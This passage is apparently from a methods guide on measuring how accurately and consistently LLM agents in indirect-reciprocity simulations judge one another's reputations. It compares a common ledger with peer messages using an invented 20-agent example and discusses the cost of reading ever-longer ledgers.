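2. Build a reference list of reputations. Start with everyone good, go through the acts in order, and apply the assessment rule without error, using the reference list for the recipient's reputation.
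3. Calculate accuracy as the share of opinions that match the reference list.
4. Repeat the run with the ledger or messages switched off, and compare the correlations.

An invented example shows why all these figures are necessary. The reference list has 16 good agents and 4 bad ones. The ledger wrongly lists one good agent as bad and one bad agent as good, and everyone believes it. With peer messages, two of the 19 observers are wrong about each agent.

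| | h | h_G | ρ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ledger | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Peer messages | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 89% |

Accuracy is almost the same, but the errors affect different agents. With the ledger, one innocent agent receives no help and one bad agent receives help from everyone. With peer messages, every good agent loses the help of two others.

If h_G is below 1 with a common ledger, the record of reads helps to show whether agents saw different entries or interpreted the same entries differently. With peer messages, the origin of each message matters most, because without it ten reports of ten acts look the same as one rumour that ten agents repeat.

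Measuring κ requires several agents to judge the same act, but in two of the three research systems only the recipient judges it. The designer can show a sample of recorded acts to copies of several agents and check whether the copies misjudge the same acts.

A ledger also becomes too long to read in full as the number of agents grows. Zhu and colleagues put the entire log into every agent's instructions, which works for 36 comments. If each pair of 100 agents met once, there would be 4,950 comments of up to 150 words, or about 740,000 words at most. The researchers suggest retrieving only the comments about the current partner, about 50 in this case. Each entry should also state the recipient's reputation at the time of the act. Otherwise, agents would have to fall back on Image Scoring, as Sommerfeld's participants did.
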